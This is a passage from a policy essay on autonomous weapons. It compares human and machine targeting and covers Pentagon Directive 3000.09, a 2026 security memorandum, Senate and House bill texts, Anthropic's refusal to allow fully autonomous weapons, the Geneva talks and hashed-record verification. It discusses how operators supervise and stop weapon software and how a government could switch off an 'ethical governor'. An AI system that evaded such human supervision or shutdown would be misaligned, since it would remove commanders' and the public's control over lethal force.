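Both methods that use the weapon are much better than the mortars, so insisting on the mortars would require a very strong reason. Choosing between those two methods is harder. The officer may cause an extra death by delaying the attack or overruling a correct recommendation. If only expected deaths mattered, the commander should let the weapon attack by itself. Asaro would keep the officer, and would have to accept one more expected death to keep the decision human. The comparison would change if the officer's review saved lives on balance, or if jamming made the review impossible.

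Such a duty also applies only to an attack that would be justified anyway. A more accurate weapon doesn't give an army a reason to attack more often, and the commander should compare each method with waiting until the town is empty. The figures have to come from realistic tests, because a manufacturer's claim wouldn't be enough to create the duty.

### Losing the soldiers who might refuse

Schmitt notes that soldiers must disobey manifestly unlawful orders. Some do refuse, and others miss on purpose, warn the victims or talk to a journalist afterwards. Heyns worries that governments could use autonomous weapons to crush demonstrations and terrorise their own people, and cites the observation that robots don't question their commanders or stage coups.

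Schmitt thinks critics put too much faith in human feeling. He points to Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur, where emotion helped drive atrocities. Arkin's survey figures suggest that many soldiers would stay silent about a comrade's crime. But soldiers' ability to refuse orders still matters, because machines and soldiers protect against different dangers. A well-programmed robot might not join a vengeful platoon in killing villagers against orders. If the government ordered the killing, only people could refuse.

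The number of people involved also matters. Suppose each person ordered to massacre civilians has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one will refuse is 99% if the order requires 100 soldiers, but only 14% if it requires three operators. Real soldiers influence one another. A single refusal may not stop the killing, but it can persuade others to refuse or leave a witness who will testify.

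Engineers could try to design the weapon to refuse unlawful orders. Asaro describes Arkin's proposal for an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack it classified as unlawful. It might block a crime ordered by a junior officer, but a government that controls the software could change the rules or switch the governor off. Arkin mentions that armed forces may be reluctant to give robots the right to refuse an order.

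## Which rules exist, and do they reach the most worrying uses?

Governments can switch off safeguards in their own weapons' software, so limits also have to come from outside the software. National law and policy, the companies that sell the technology, and agreements between states can all provide them.

Three hypothetical cases help test these rules. In the first, one operator sends 50 drones to find and destroy tanks in a district. In the second, an officer approves a list of 1,000 buildings to bomb, spending 20 seconds on each. In the third, a program combines satellite and radar data and shows a president an estimated 98% chance that a nuclear attack is under way.

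### The Pentagon's directive

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2016 American statement that the vagueness is deliberate, because the right level depends on where and how a weapon operates. This flexibility is reasonable for a rule that covers both a ship's gun and a loitering munition, but it makes violations hard to prove.

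The directive is more specific about procedure. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. The officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, will stop or ask for instructions. They also check that testing is realistic and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

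Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected don't need this senior review. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, as long as they fire at objects and not people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

The directive doesn't ban any type of weapon. Breaking Defense reported that Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the automation-bias experiments who ran the Pentagon office behind the 2023 revision, said so at the time. The directive also allows weapons that choose their own targets, and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A Pentagon official gave a different impression in June 2026, telling NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop".

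The official may have been describing current practice. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous weapon for offensive use, though the Pentagon hasn't directly ruled it out. But the Pentagon could change that practice without changing the directive.

The Pentagon has also been slow to carry out its own plans. The directive relies partly on a separate strategy for responsible AI, which sets out 64 tasks. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that 29 were unfinished in April 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The office in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and a council meant to coordinate the work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials said that AI projects, including weapons,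 don't always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). These findings concern AI policy in general and don't show that anyone has broken Directive 3000.09.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. The update is supposed to ensure the "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". The memorandum also requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor and correct them. It doesn't mention the standard of appropriate human judgment, so the Pentagon could keep, sharpen or drop that standard.

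The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text remains the best public guide to American policy. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, so some of the policy may be secret.

CSIS wants the new version of the directive to treat software that directs weapons as a weapon system in its own right. The directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it does, though people tend to use the term for the drone or missile that strikes. A program that assigns targets to 50 drones and orders the attack is selecting and engaging targets in the directive's sense. Without the change CSIS wants, the Pentagon could classify each drone as a machine that only follows orders, even if a program gave those orders and no person had chosen the targets.

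The argument is persuasive for swarms but less helpful for target lists. CSIS's proposed definition still covers only software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, so it would miss a program that produces a target list an officer approves in seconds. CSIS also suggests covering any AI agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That would probably cover target-list programs, but it might also cover programs that sort surveillance photographs, and a few senior officials could hardly review them all. A more workable rule would require the full review for software that can order an attack and a lighter one for software that advises.

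### The 2027 defence bill

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, but it would need Congress to change a law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee added detailed rules on autonomous weapons to the annual defence policy bill. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the rules would require that operators can supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record the data and logic behind the choice of targets, and keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The bill would also ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

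The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, so it wasn't trying to keep these weapons out of service. It would make a testing office responsible for checking that the weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

Much of the text follows the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill shows how hard it is to define appropriate human judgment. Its two "levels of human judgment" for weapons are really levels of risk. A weapon is at level 1 if its failure would pose little or no danger to life, and at level 2 if the danger would be moderate or high. The bill doesn't specify how much a person must know or do at either level.

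An AI program that isn't a weapon is placed at the higher level if it uses protected personal data or if its failure could severely disrupt a mission. Danger to civilians isn't part of that test, so a program that mistook a school for a barracks might stay at the lower level.

The Coons-Reed bill also has an exemption for weapons that no human continuously monitors. It would apply only if the defense secretary found such a weapon safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and notified Congress, and no defense committee objected within 30 days. This would let the military use weapons that had proved better than supervised ones, while giving legislators a chance to question the evidence. The Senate committee didn't copy the bill word for word, so its version may differ on these details.

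The House Armed Services Committee's version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon, which would have to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind. But this version covers more kinds of software. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the Pentagon would need guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force, including the development of targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told the magazine that this would be a big change because it would apply to the kind of software used to plan strikes in Iran. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supported oversight but feared that restrictions wouldn't loosen quickly enough as the software improved.

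According to Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House committee released a final version of the bill on 8 December 2026. This version may differ from what the two committees wrote in the summer, and it becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it.

### Anthropic's two refusals

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, whose model Claude was already part of the Maven targeting system, was reportedly willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading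 AI systems aren't reliable enough to power them. That objection could lapse if the models became more reliable. The Pentagon wasn't publicly known to be using Claude or any similar model inside an autonomous weapon.

In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company, and the two sides ended up in a legal dispute. NSPM-11, which doesn't name Anthropic, then turned the government's position into general policy. It requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can block or disable AI that the military depends on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

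The government argues that elected leaders and the officers under them, not suppliers, are accountable for how a war is fought. On this view, a company that could withdraw a tool during an operation would have a veto without a mandate from voters. CSIS makes a practical version of this argument, recommending that the military own its orchestration software so that a chief executive can't take it away.

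A company can reply that it knows its model's weaknesses better than the buyer does, and that nobody should have to sell a product for a task it can't perform safely. "Any lawful use" is also a weak limit where the law permits so much. American policy allows autonomous weapons that pass a review, which can be waived.

Anthropic's refusal was a useful warning from people who understood the technology, but it is a poor substitute for a public rule because the Pentagon can turn to another supplier and Anthropic can change its mind. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that puts people at the centre of decisions about force. The question would then no longer be up to Anthropic or the Pentagon.

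### The Geneva talks

Many governments that want international rules favour banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. The ICRC has recommended a version of this since 2021. Its version would ban all autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose effects their users can't adequately predict. It would allow others only against objects that are military by nature, and only where civilians are absent. It would also limit how long a weapon could operate, how large an area it could cover and how many times it could strike, and would require that a person be able to supervise it and switch it off.

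A Russian attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows why the second part matters. Moffett (2026) writes in *Faster, not wiser* that the drones were beyond their operators' control and that AI guided them towards fuel canisters near a petrol station. One miscalculated its path and exploded beside three people who were running for shelter, killing them. Moffett calls this the first reported use of an autonomous weapon against civilians, but the drone was targeting objects, so a ban on targeting people wouldn't have covered it. The ICRC's other limits would have ruled out the attack, since fuel canisters aren't military by nature and civilians were nearby.

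The United Nations had hoped for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Instead, after 13 years of discussion, a conference in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years, until late 2028, to draft a text. Governments left open whether it will be legally binding.

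The UN Secretary-General, the ICRC and governments including Austria have called for a binding treaty. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules. Both have long argued that the existing law of war applies to these weapons. The Trump administration has objected more broadly to global governance of military AI.

The conference took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. Supporters of a treaty could accept a text of uncertain status or risk getting nothing. The compromise let work on rules begin without committing the United States or Russia to obey them.

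Governments that want a treaty could also negotiate one elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this, with treaties completed in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. If these three also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would still bind its members and might put pressure on the three, but it wouldn't legally restrain some of the countries with the most advanced military technology.

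### What Washington and Beijing said in November

Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026).

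If Bessent's account is right, the understanding covers far more than the two countries' 2024 statement, which was only about decisions to use nuclear weapons. But human involvement in every strike doesn't guarantee careful review, since an officer who approves a building every 20 seconds is also involved in every strike.

A more practical step came in September, when the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). If an unmanned boat fired by mistake, its owner could use the channel to explain the mistake before the other side retaliated. That would help only if the fighting were slow enough for people to talk and the other side believed the explanation.

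### The rules applied to the three cases

| Rule or proposal | 50 drones, one operator | 1,000 targets, 20 seconds each | AI in nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review if the drones select the targets | Not covered | Not covered |
| Senate committee's text | Supervision, a means of stopping the drones, and records | Unclear | Bans only a launch decision by AI |
| House committee's text | Pentagon updates its directive | Pentagon must write guidelines | Possibly covered by those guidelines |
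| Anthropic's two refusals | No Claude in fully autonomous weapons | Not covered | Not covered |
| ICRC's proposal | Limits on targets, place and time | Not covered | Not covered |
| Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks | A human must be involved | Already satisfied | Already satisfied |

Whether the drones need senior review depends largely on the operator's order. They need it if they are sent against tanks in general, but not if they are sent against a particular formation. Just Security describes a case in between, in which scouts spot a formation but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives 20 minutes later. The directive doesn't settle whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that might have belonged to the formation.

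Jamming creates a harder problem for the Senate's rules, because an operator can't stop drones after losing contact with them. Congress could require drones to break off whenever they lose contact, but armies want autonomy largely so that drones can carry on without it. A compromise would be to limit the area and running time of the drones, which would contain the damage from a mistake but not prevent the mistake.

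Most of the rules don't apply to the target list because an officer formally selects every building. The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. The Coons-Reed bill covers "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, but it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so lawyers could argue over whether targeting software is exempt. The House wording clearly covers such software. But none of these texts sets a minimum time for each approval or requires the officer to check a source the software hasn't processed. The Pentagon could choose whether to add these requirements to its guidelines.

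The rules on nuclear weapons mostly concern the decision to launch. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a ban on using AI for nuclear targeting, but the Senate committee left it out of its text, which also doesn't restrict AI in early warning. The General Assembly's resolution and the American, British and French pledge do cover early warning, but they still allow governments to show a president the 98% estimate.

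### Checking a limit on software

Rivals also need a way to check that the other side is keeping to a limit. Arms inspectors can count missile silos because silos are large and stay in one place. A drone that waits for approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and the difference may be a single setting. An army could also change the software after inspectors had examined it.

Governments also have good reason to keep the software secret. An enemy who learned how a drone recognises tanks could build better decoys. The problem is worse for nuclear warning, since a rival who studied the software might learn how to hide an attack from it or trigger a false alarm.

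In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking records of attacks instead of the software. For each attack, an army would store a sealed record of what the operator saw and ordered. A computer would turn the record into a *hash*, a short code that would almost certainly change if anybody altered the record. The army could give inspectors the hashes while keeping the records secret. If an attack looked suspicious, inspectors could ask for that one record, recalculate its hash and see whether it matched the one they already had.

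Inspectors could also check records at random. Suppose an army has made 10,000 attacks and 1% of them lacked a person's approval. Inspectors who examined 300 records would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. The records would also show how long each approval took, which would help with the target list. The Senate committee's record-keeping rule could provide some of this information within the United States, though Congress would be checking its own country's armed forces rather than a rival's.

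But an army could leave some attacks out of the records, or fake the approval before sealing the record. Inspectors would have to compare them with wreckage, satellite images and witnesses' accounts. The method also works only after an attack, so it can't reassure a government that its rival's drones will wait for orders on the first day of a war.

Another approach is to limit things that inspectors can see, as Geist and Lohn suggested for weapons that threaten mobile launchers. Two navies could likewise agree to keep armed unmanned boats a certain distance apart, or limit how many they send into a disputed strait. Satellites and patrols could check this without either navy revealing its code, and the distance would give people time to intervene if a boat's software made a mistake. This approach would not work for small drones hidden in lorries, because inspectors could not see them.
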